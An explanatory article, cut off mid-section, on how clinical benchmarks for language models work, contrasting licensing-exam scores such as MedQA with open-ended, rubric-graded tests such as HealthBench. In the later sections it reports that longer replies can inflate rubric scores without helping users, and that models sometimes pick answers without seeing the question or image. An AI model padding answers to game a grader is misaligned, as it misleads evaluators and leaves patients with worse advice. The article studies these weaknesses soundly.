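# Open-ended clinical benchmarks for language models and what they add to licensing-exam scores

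## From licensing exams to open-ended health conversations

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of medical tasks and a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with one another and with doctors. For years most of these benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the best models now answer more than 95% of those questions correctly. In an open-ended benchmark, the model writes its own reply instead of choosing from a list, or it questions a patient and then decides what to do. A person or another program then judges how good the result is.

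### One headache, two formats

Here is an invented question in the style of a licensing exam:

> A 71-year-old woman comes to the physician because of a 3-week history of right-sided headache. Her jaw aches when she chews. This morning she lost the vision in her right eye for about five minutes. Her temperature is 37.7 °C, and her right temple is tender. Her erythrocyte sedimentation rate is 94 mm/h (normal: under 30). Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?
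>
> (A) Sumatriptan
> (B) High-dose glucocorticoids today
> (C) MRI of the head, with treatment once the result is back
> (D) Temporal artery biopsy, with treatment once the result is back

The answer is B. The findings point to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can permanently blind a patient within days, so treatment starts before a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. This case is a vignette, test writers' term for a short, edited case that contains all the necessary facts.

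Now suppose that the woman's daughter types the problem into a chatbot:

> my mom is 71 and has had a headache on one side for like 3 weeks, tylenol barely touches it. her jaw also hurts when she eats so I'm thinking its the new dentures?? she sees her doctor a week from thursday, ok to leave it till then?

It is the same woman with the same disease, but a model that picks B every time may still handle this message badly. The message omits the lost vision, perhaps because the mother never mentioned it. It also omits the tender temple and the blood test, which nobody has ordered yet. To reply well, the model has to ask about the mother's eyesight unprompted. The daughter has proposed a date more than a week away and hopes to hear that it is fine, but a doctor should see her mother today.

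The reply also has to be worded so that the daughter can use it. "High-dose glucocorticoids" doesn't help her, because she cannot prescribe them. She needs to know where to take her mother, what to tell the doctor there, and why it is risky to blame the dentures, preferably without a lecture. Nobody could be sure from her message that her mother has arteritis, since many headaches with a sore jaw turn out to be harmless. An honest reply includes this uncertainty and still makes clear that her mother needs to be seen today. The exam doesn't measure how well a candidate conveys uncertainty, since one who barely leans toward B scores the same as one who is certain.

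Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) list two of these differences among the limits of their own study, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*: the choice is already narrowed to four options, and the questions are written on the assumption that the supplied facts are enough to decide.

### What doctors' exams are for

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors, each under its own rules. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) gives them a common standard. According to the USMLE program, the exam dates from 1992, and before then candidates could qualify for a license through more than one exam. The USMLE has three parts, called Steps. According to the American Medical Association's guide, *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*, Step 1 covers the basic sciences, Step 2 CK covers the clinical knowledge needed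 to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers the knowledge and decision-making needed to practice independently. Several hundred volunteers, mostly medical educators and clinicians, write and update the material, and at least two committees review every question.

A person who sits these exams has also spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, where teachers could watch them with patients. The written exam checks one part of their readiness. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) call these exams proxies for human readiness, which test makers refined over decades by observing human candidates, and see no compelling reason to assume that the proxies work the same way for a language model.

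Medical schools examine practical skill separately. In the older form of practical exam, two examiners tested a student on a few real patients, and the mark depended a good deal on which patients and examiners the student got. In the 1970s, medical teachers in Scotland developed a replacement, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates rotate through a circuit of short stations, usually five to ten minutes each. At one station, a candidate may take a history from an actor who plays a breathless patient from a written brief. At another, the candidate may listen to a heart or interpret an X-ray. Every candidate goes through the same stations, and examiners score each performance against a checklist they agreed on beforehand.

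The first OSCEs included multiple-choice questions, but candidates answered them at a separate station after seeing the patient and could not go back. This kept them from using the options as hints about what to look for. The designers were worried about such cueing half a century before anyone raised the same concern about language models.

The usual map of all these tests is a pyramid with four levels, which the medical educator George Miller put forward in 1990. Miller's *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990) is still the standard reference, and Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, gives the levels in brief: knows, knows how, shows how, does. The headache can illustrate each:

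- **Knows.** A student remembers that giant cell arteritis can cause blindness. Plain multiple-choice questions test this.
- **Knows how.** The student applies the fact to the vignette above and picks B. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, place essays, problem-solving exercises and longer multiple-choice formats here.
- **Shows how.** An actor plays the daughter, and the student has to get to the question about eyesight within the time allowed. This is the level of the OSCE.
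- **Does.** A doctor takes the daughter's call on an ordinary afternoon with a full waiting room and no examiner. Only observation of real practice, or an audit of its records, reaches this level.

The same levels apply to models. Licensing-exam questions test the two lower levels. A test in which the model interviews a simulated patient belongs to the third, and a study has to follow real patients or clinicians who use the model to reach the top. A single written reply to the daughter's message falls between the second and third levels, because the model has to produce the advice itself but nobody responds to it.

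Tests higher on the pyramid are not necessarily better. Norcini calls the idea that tests of actual practice reflect routine performance better than exams do "sensible but still unproved." Witheridge and colleagues criticize the OSCE because examiners score visible behavior and have to guess at the reasoning behind it. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students whose OSCE scores did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning or accuracy. That is one small study at one school, but the same problem applies to models. A model can ask the right question about eyesight just because doctors in its training text tend to ask it, and still earn the checklist point.

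### How exam questions became the standard test

The most widely used set of exam questions is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They collected questions from real and mock licensing exams that were freely available online. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. For each English question they deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four, so guessing scores about 25%.

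Some MedQA questions ask for a single fact. Others are vignettes, which can leave out much of a doctor's work. In one of Jin and colleagues' samples, a 27-year-old man has pain when he urinates. The decisive fact, unprotected sex on a recent trip, comes out "when asked about recent travel," and the case also gives his temperature, his urine results and a negative culture. A clinician has already thought to ask about travel and to order the tests, so the test-taker only has to pick chlamydia from a list.

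The exam format is convenient for benchmarking, though, because the questions are free, a computer can mark thousands of answers in seconds, and doctors and hospital managers already know what passing the USMLE means. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most commonly MedQA.

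In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% on the English questions. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and then chose an option. The first passing result came from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), which reports 60.2% for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, when it was shown five worked examples with the reasoning written out. The same paper gives the human pass mark as 60% and an expert's score as 87%. That December, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM.

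Two months later, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) brought the subject to a much wider audience. It found that ChatGPT, with no special medical training, performed at or near the passing threshold on all three Steps. By the end of 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.1% and 86.5% on MedQA, according to the table of past results in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). Both scores were within a percentage point of the expert figure.

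Scores had only a little further to rise. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models released in 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national exam, and all four scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Half of those questions came from the 2025 exam, whose official questions and answers appeared after the models' training data ended. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on MedQA at a low reasoning setting, and it scored 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers out of 1,273.

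### Why researchers looked elsewhere

A test on which every good model scores about 95% cannot rank good models, a problem benchmark designers call saturation. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on MedQA in September 2026, and the top four scored between 93.95% and 94.66%. The gap between first and fourth place was nine questions, and each score has a margin of error of more than one percentage point in either direction. Liu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between any two of the four models they tested.

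Harder multiple-choice questions can address saturation. On MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams, the best score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study was 83.8%, below the expert's 90%. The stronger reason to change the format is that a model can do well on exams and still give worse health advice than a doctor. Evidence of this is about as old as the first passing scores. When Singhal and colleagues set their MedQA record with Flan-PaLM, they also had it write long answers to health questions from the public, and a panel of clinicians rated them. The panel found 61.9% of the model's answers in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. It judged that 29.7% of the model's answers could lead to harm, against 6.5% of the clinicians' answers.

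The team then tuned the model on a few examples of good answers and called the result Med-PaLM. Its agreement with consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.8%. A few examples can hardly have taught the model much medicine, so much of the problem was presumably in how it used and expressed what it had already learned. A multiple-choice score would not have shown that problem or most of the improvement.

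By 2024 some researchers wanted to test models the way medical schools test students. In *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic*, Mehandru, Miao and colleagues (2024) proposed "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations," in which models would work through simulated clinical settings and evaluators would score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Benchmarks of roughly this kind soon followed. The *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap* review, which covers work up to August 2025, counts 39 medical benchmarks, 23 of them published after 2023. It classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mix of both.

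The reviewers also report that leading models score 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests but only 45% to 69% on the practice tests, and they conclude that exam success does not translate into clinical competence. They may well be right, but these numbers support that conclusion only weakly. An exam score is the share of questions answered correctly, whereas the 60% they list for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of health conversations, is a share of the points available under criteria that physicians wrote. A good doctor would not necessarily score 85% on that scale.

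### The parts of an open-ended test

A multiple-choice benchmark needs little more than questions and an answer key. Designers of an open-ended benchmark have to supply five parts, most of which have a counterpart in the OSCE.

| Part | Licensing-exam question | OSCE station | Open-ended test of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Vignette from a committee | Written brief for the station | Invented messages, real questions from the public, published cases or patient records |
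| Someone who answers questions | Nobody, since the facts are in the text | Usually an actor | Another language model, an actor or a real patient; nobody, if the model gives a single reply |
| Scoring scheme | Answer key | Checklist | Often rubric criteria: statements of what a good answer should contain or avoid, with points attached |
| Grader | Computer that compares letters | Examiner at the station | Physicians or a second language model |
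| Human comparison | Pass mark and candidates' scores | Other candidates at the same stations | Doctors who do the same task under stated conditions |

Each part can distort the score. If a language model plays the daughter and mentions the lost vision in its first message because the case file contains it, the hard part of the task disappears and what remains is close to the original vignette. If the rubric gives five points for naming giant cell arteritis and one for telling the daughter to go today, a reply could earn most of the marks without telling her to go. Mehandru and colleagues called for panels of human judges because individual evaluators may disagree on complicated clinical tasks. The comparison with doctors also depends on its conditions, since a physician with two minutes and no reference books will write a different reply from one with half an hour and a library.

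## What a licensing-exam score does and does not show

When a company announces that its model scored 95% on MedQA, people infer that the model would also help the woman with the headache, or her daughter. That inference can be wrong even if the exam is marked perfectly. Psychologists have studied such inferences since the 1950s, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They call a test valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

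### Criterion, content and construct

The classical theory distinguishes three kinds of validity. Alaa and colleagues want makers of medical benchmarks to adopt this theory. They explain it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures how severely depressed someone is.

A test has *criterion validity* if its scores correlate with some outcome outside the test. For the Beck inventory, the outcome could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis in the same week or a suicide attempt years later. For MedQA, it could be how often a model reaches the right diagnosis for actual patients.

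*Content validity* is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. In 1982, a researcher compared the Beck inventory with the nine official criteria for depression and found that it covered six well and two only in part, with no question about agitation. An exam for family doctors with no questions about children would have a similar gap, even if its scores predicted who became a good doctor.

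A test has *construct validity* if differences in score come from differences in the ability it is meant to measure. A surgery exam written in difficult English also measures English, so a good surgeon who reads English poorly could fail it. Researchers check that scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and don't correlate too closely with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

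Following a 1989 argument by the psychologist Samuel Messick, theorists have come to treat all evidence of validity as evidence for construct validity in a broad sense. They also attach validity to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself. So although researchers have checked USMLE scores against doctors' later professional success, scores on the same questions can still be invalid for judging a chatbot.

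### Taking away the right answer

A model can pick the right option because it has worked through the case or because that option resembles the right answers in its training text, and its score is the same either way. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two apart in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers." A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68, with instructions to reason step by step.

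The patient and the medical facts stay the same when the correct answer is removed, so a model that works out the treatment for itself should choose "none." All six models did worse, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. The worst affected fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The two models trained to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops: DeepSeek-R1 went from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The number of questions is small, however. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points amounts to six questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9 points.

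Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns and are more brittle than their scores suggest. But altering a question also changes what it tests. Suppose the headache case loses option B, the immediate glucocorticoids, and gains "None of the other answers." The other options are sumatriptan, an MRI before treatment, or a biopsy before treatment, and the student must still choose the "most appropriate" next step. A biopsy is a good idea for this woman, and only the delay is wrong, so a student who knows the disease well might choose it as the best option available. The original question required only a comparison of the options, while the new one requires deciding whether the best remaining option is bad enough to reject. The clinician in the study probably ran into cases like this, since 32 of the 100 altered questions did not pass.

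People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average fell from 61% to 42% on such questions, a larger drop than o3-mini's. We wouldn't conclude from this that students don't reason. Bedi and colleagues' exact test is hard to give to people, though, because they would soon notice that "none" is always right. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) gives this as the reason for trying a similar exam on models only.

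Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, a general collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Scores stayed close to normal when the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, so the models are reluctant to choose it rather than confused by its presence. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gives the likely explanation in its title.

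In Tam and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell much less in mathematics than in business ethics, which somewhat supports Bedi and colleagues. In mathematics, a solver can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't among the options. A model that could do the same for a patient would lose little accuracy. But Tam's team also showed that the result can change a lot without any gain in knowledge. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions with "none" options. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where "none" was a wrong option. On ordinary questions it barely changed, going from 63.2% to 63.6%. This looks more like a lower threshold for choosing "none" than better reasoning. Even a correct "none" is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025)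 reports that GPT-4o sometimes chose a correct "something else" after faulty reasoning.

The clearest evidence that models are reluctant to reject every answer offered comes from *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The study removed the right answer from three sets of medical questions and varied the wording of an option that let models avoid choosing a wrong one. On difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, with three wrong answers left, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it read "None of the above," 25% of the time when it read "I don't know," and 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance." The cases and the wrong answers were identical, so medical reasoning cannot explain the difference. Several other models, including all four of Google's Gemma 3 models, chose "None of the above" less often than they would have by picking at random.

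So the substitution test does not establish that models fail to reason about medicine, but it does expose a fault that matters outside exams. Patients often arrive with a short list of explanations that are all wrong, just as the daughter's only explanation, the new dentures, was wrong.

Newer models do better. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, ran a similar substitution on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four scored between 92% and 96% on 100 ordinary MedQA questions. When the right answer was removed, they picked a wrong option in 6% to 18% of cases, and in 8% to 16% on a larger set of 300. The range in Bedi and colleagues' study was 16% to 57%. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Afrasyab gave the models a strong hint by telling them that one option might mean that the answer was not listed. On the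 other hand, a program made the substitutions and no clinician screened them, so some of the "wrong" choices may be defensible.

Afrasyab also removed the patient's description from the 300 questions, leaving only the final question and the options, and added an option stating that there was not enough information to answer. The models still chose one of the medical options 9% to 22% of the time. Shuffling the options made no detectable difference for three of the four models, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better after it. These results give little support to the older complaint that models favor certain positions in a multiple-choice list.

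Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, changed the format in more ways. Besides substituting "none," they broke up combined options such as "answers C and D are correct," so that a model had to name every correct statement and no others. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Part of this loss arises because the new format is harder to guess and gives no partial credit. A random guess among five options is right one time in five, but five true-or-false statements allow 31 different answers, even if at least one must be true. A model that finds two of three correct statements gets no points. One small medical model, MediPhi, did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals, which Lasik and colleagues attributed to its tendency to choose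 "None of the answers is correct."

### Shortcuts and memory

A model can sometimes choose the correct answer without seeing the question. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% when shown only the four answer options, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 46.8% in medical ethics, because an option that mentions informed consent is usually right and one that proposes withholding information from the patient is usually wrong.

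*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on questions that should be impossible to answer without the accompanying image, and withheld the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 66.3% when it could see the image. GPT-4o got the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly declined to choose, which was the sensible response. An ordinary exam has the same flaw, since it scores a blank the same as a wrong answer.

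Ten points above guessing is still far below 95%, so tricks with the options cannot account for much of a top score. Memorization could also raise scores, because the MedQA questions have been public for years. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed fourteen models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. Yet their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. If models had memorized older exams, they should do worse on new ones, but Lasik and colleagues compared Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026 and found no clear decline on the newest. These methods are indirect, since outsiders can't inspect the training data, but the results are consistent with the high scores on the recent Japanese exam.

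The models seem to know the medicine that the exams test, but the multiple-choice format also raises their scores considerably. Without the answer options, the average accuracy of the models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

### From exam questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues put criterion validity to a direct test with records from a large academic medical center. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in standard medical vocabularies. For each question they then retrieved ten progress notes in which a physician had put that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan." Every exam question thus had ten real patients attached to it, and the team could see whether a model that got the question right also got the patients right. They express this as a conditional probability:

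α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

If exam answers predicted clinical decisions perfectly, α would be 1. The table below shows the results for seven models, with a last column that is not in the paper but is calculated from the other three.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | α | Implied accuracy on real cases after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
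| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Alaa and colleagues compare α, a model's accuracy on real cases attached to the MedQA questions it answered correctly, with its overall accuracy on real cases. They see little improvement and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. For GPT-4, α is 0.29 and overall accuracy is 0.28. But overall accuracy already includes the cases used to calculate α, so it is more informative to compare α with β, the accuracy on cases attached to questions the model got wrong. If m is the MedQA accuracy, r is the overall accuracy on real cases, and r and α come from the same set of cases, then r = mα + (1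 − m)β, and so β = (r − mα) / (1 − m).

For Llama 3 this gives 0.39, well below its α of 0.56. For PMY MedLlama the gap is larger, 0.45 against 0.09. Within most of these models, a right answer on the exam was a fairly good sign that the model would handle similar patients correctly, although every model except Llama 3 still failed on more than half of them.

The exam is even less useful for comparing models. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the hospital notes, while GPT-4 did nearly the reverse. Across all seven models, the two rankings were almost unrelated, so using MedQA to choose a model for this hospital would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

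That result has several limitations. It covers only seven models, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which presumably reflects its caution or the prompt more than its medical knowledge. GPT-4 also scored 71% on MedQA, far below the 86.1% that others had measured, so the set-up did not produce its best performance. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and current models are several generations newer. The matching is also crude, as the team acknowledges. Ten patients whose doctors planned glucocorticoids might have asthma, lupus or a transplanted kidney, and none of them would necessarily resemble a woman with arteritis.

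Alaa and colleagues found gaps in MedQA's content validity using the same records. They sorted exam questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The notes also contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes. The one important finding in a hospital note may be hidden among old diagnoses and routine test results.

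### Exam rankings and clinical studies

A single hospital may not be representative. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) instead pooled 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies by other researchers. For each clinical task, it ranked the models by performance and used Spearman's correlation to compare that ranking with their rankings on various benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

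MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical performance of the medical benchmarks, at 0.59. The benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average.

Even the correlation of 0.59 may overstate how closely exam scores track clinical performance, because much of the "clinical" evidence resembles an exam. In 66% of the evaluations the models answered multiple-choice questions, and 39% of the material came from quizzes and specialist board exams. The answer format seems to matter less than the type of material. The correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks in which people rated the output. By type of material, MedQA correlated at 0.76 with results on board-exam questions and at 0.54 with results on clinical vignettes.

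The correlation also varied by type of work. It was 0.80 for treatment decisions (based on only five tasks), 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for overall management of a patient, and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical texts. The daughter's message falls under patients' questions, where exam scores predict performance only moderately well.

The results also raise doubt about MedQA's discriminant validity, meaning whether it measures medical ability in particular. MedQA scores correlated at 0.81 with other medical benchmarks but at 0.87 with general ones, such as tests of logic, mathematics and programming. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that have little to do with medicine, predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA did, with a correlation of 0.54. Large, well-trained models are probably better at nearly everything, and a good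 part of what MedQA measures is probably this general ability.

Kim and Yoon estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them, and the average clinical task compared fewer than four models. Their collection ranges from small, weak models to GPT-4o and includes no reasoning models. Across that range, a moderate correlation helps rule out the weak models, but it does not show that the exam can separate today's best models, whose MedQA scores are within a point of each other.

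### Comparing exams with practice tests

The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* compares exam and practice scores that use different scales, and the comparison is weaker still because the practice results come from different models on different tasks. The lowest practice result, about 46%, is o3-mini's score on DiagnosisArena, a set of 1,113 difficult cases from medical journals. The review counts this result as evidence that models fall short in practice, although practicing physicians average 20% on the same cases. The reviewers rate their certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low.

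Giving the same models easier and harder tasks within one benchmark makes for a better comparison. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with 1,536 items from Chinese-language sources, all written by physicians and scored on a common scale from 0 to 1. Ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of clinical guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardized cases, and 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios built around real laboratory results. The ranking of the models also changed from level to level, so the guideline test would have been a poor way to choose a model for the laboratory scenarios.

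On the laboratory scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant clinical information but only about 0.16 both for matching it to evidence and for making recommendations. We would need doctors' scores on the same items to know whether 0.16 is a poor result or reflects demanding criteria. *GAPS* (2025) reports a similar decline for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. They were strong at recalling and explaining facts and weakest where the evidence was sparse or conflicting. Exam writers avoid such cases because their questions need one defensible answer.

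### Why exam questions are still useful

The exams are still useful because they can be marked quickly and objectively, which allows comparisons on a larger scale than written answers do. Freyer and colleagues compared 28 systems on the MedQA test set, repeating some of the runs, and collected 68,742 results. Reading that many written answers would take years of physicians' time. The team explicitly chose MedQA for a controlled comparison and not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning, which seems the right way to use it.

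A low score is also more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know that arteritis can blind a patient is unlikely to give the daughter good advice, whatever its manner. This matters most for small models, which hospitals can run on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. Small models are still far from saturating MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, and only two of the six smaller models in their main comparison beat the human expert. Despite its faults, MedQA was narrowly the best single predictor of clinical performance among the fifteen benchmarks that Kim and Yoon compared.

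A fixed answer key also makes experiments easy. Guo and colleagues could send their models more than 2.6 million queries because a program could mark every reply. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of exam scores comes from altered exam questions.

Alaa and colleagues criticize benchmarks but expect them to remain the easiest way to compare new models. They point out that a simulated patient is also a constructed test and needs validation as much as MedQA does. They propose that each hospital compare a public benchmark with its own records and publish only how well the benchmark predicted those records, so that no patient data would have to leave the hospital.

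## Grading written answers against physicians' criteria

Two good replies to the daughter's message might not share a sentence, so an answer key can't be used to grade them. Physicians can instead write rubric criteria for each conversation beforehand. The best-known benchmark that works this way is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that checking each reply against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations."

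The conversations are invented. Language models generated some, people trying to make models fail produced others, and OpenAI selected for difficulty. (The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a guide to an open version of the test, wrongly lists "real conversations" among its features.) The user may be a member of the public or a health professional. Much of the material is everyday medicine. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had a language model sort 3,667 of the conversations by specialty, and 41% fell under family or internal medicine.

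OpenAI divides the conversations into seven themes, which National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists: emergency referrals, context-seeking (whether the model asks for facts it lacks), global health, work with health data, wording that suits the reader's expertise, answers to uncertain questions, and the right amount of detail. The daughter's message could go under either of the first two. OpenAI also sorts the criteria into five "axes" by the quality they check: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following.

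### From a conversation to a score

The model under test receives the conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. A second language model, the grader, compares that reply with the physicians' criteria for the conversation and marks each one as met or not met. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as often as doctors' verdicts match one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

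*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports an average of 11.4 criteria per conversation. That makes about 57,000 over 5,000 conversations, more than the number of different criteria, so some must appear in many conversations. Most of the repeats presumably come from the 34 that OpenAI calls consensus criteria. The other criteria are mostly specific to one conversation.

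Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The negative ones describe faults, so a reply that "meets" one loses points. The formula for a single reply is:

score = (points of all criteria met, penalties included) / (sum of all positive points)

Here is an invented rubric for the daughter's message, with verdicts on three possible replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
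|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the daughter that a doctor should see her mother today | +10 | met | met | not met |
| Asks whether her mother's eyesight has changed | +5 | not met | not met | met |
| Explains in plain words why the jaw pain matters | +3 | met | met | not met |
| Says that the dentures are probably the cause | −8 | not met | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 13/18 = 0.72 | 5/18 = 0.28 | 5/18 = 0.28 |

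Reply A gives the right advice and the reason for it but leaves out the eyesight. Reply B does the same but adds that it's probably just the dentures, which lowers its score by more than half, to 0.28. Reply C, which is just one good question, also scores 0.28, even though it gives the daughter no advice and Reply B might still get the mother to a doctor today.

Only positive points go into the denominator, so the best possible score is 1, but a bad reply can score below zero. A reply that blames the dentures and says next Thursday is fine would score −8/18, or −0.44. Published descriptions of HealthBench differ on how negative scores are handled. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) immediately raises each one to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves them negative, averages over all conversations, and raises the average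 to zero if it is negative.

The choice of rule matters quite a lot because the first penalizes a model less for its worst replies. If a model gives Reply A in one conversation and the −0.44 reply in another with the same rubric, its average is 0.36 under the first rule and 0.14 under the second. OpenAI almost certainly uses the second. It reported a score of 0.0 for its model GPT-4o on a subset of 1,000 especially hard conversations, which under the first rule would require practically all of the 1,000 replies to score zero or less, but under the second would only require their average to be zero or less.

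A floor of zero also hides differences among weak models. *Rubrics as Privileged Information* tried various training methods on small open models, but nearly all of them scored zero on the hard subset, so it used another measure to tell them apart.

### One reply to a fixed conversation

HealthBench grades only the model's next reply in a conversation that is already written, including any earlier replies from the assistant. Its context-seeking theme can therefore show whether a model asks for missing facts, but not how it uses the answers. Suppose two models each earn the five points for asking about the mother's eyesight. In real life the daughter would write back, perhaps that one eye "went dark this morning but it's fine now." One model might then send them straight to the emergency department, while the other might treat the return of vision as reassuring. HealthBench would give both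 the same score because the test ends before the daughter answers.

A fixed conversation also cannot show how a model's own replies lead to problems over many turns, since someone else wrote the earlier replies. For mental health and self-harm, where this is the main worry, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model says, so that problems have time to develop.

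Allowing only one reply also changes what counts as a good answer. A doctor on the phone can ask a question and wait, but a model that gets only one message does better to ask the question and say what to do for each possible answer. Here, it would say that she should go to the emergency department now if her vision has changed, and that she still needs to see a doctor today if it hasn't. That may well be the best possible reply to this message, but as a general habit it makes replies long.

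### Longer replies collect more points

A long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. It may also incur penalties, but only for faults the physicians listed. A model could name a dozen causes of headache, attach a warning to each, and earn the points for arteritis. The daughter would then have to find the one warning that applied to her mother. OpenAI concedes in its system card that developers can raise scores this way without making their models more useful or safer.

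Its remedy is a length adjustment. The company ran several of its own models at different settings for wordiness and estimated how much the score rises with length. It treats 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words, as neutral. On HealthBench, a model loses 2.99 points on the 100-point scale for every 500 characters above that and gains as much for every 500 below:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (mean length − 2,000) / 500

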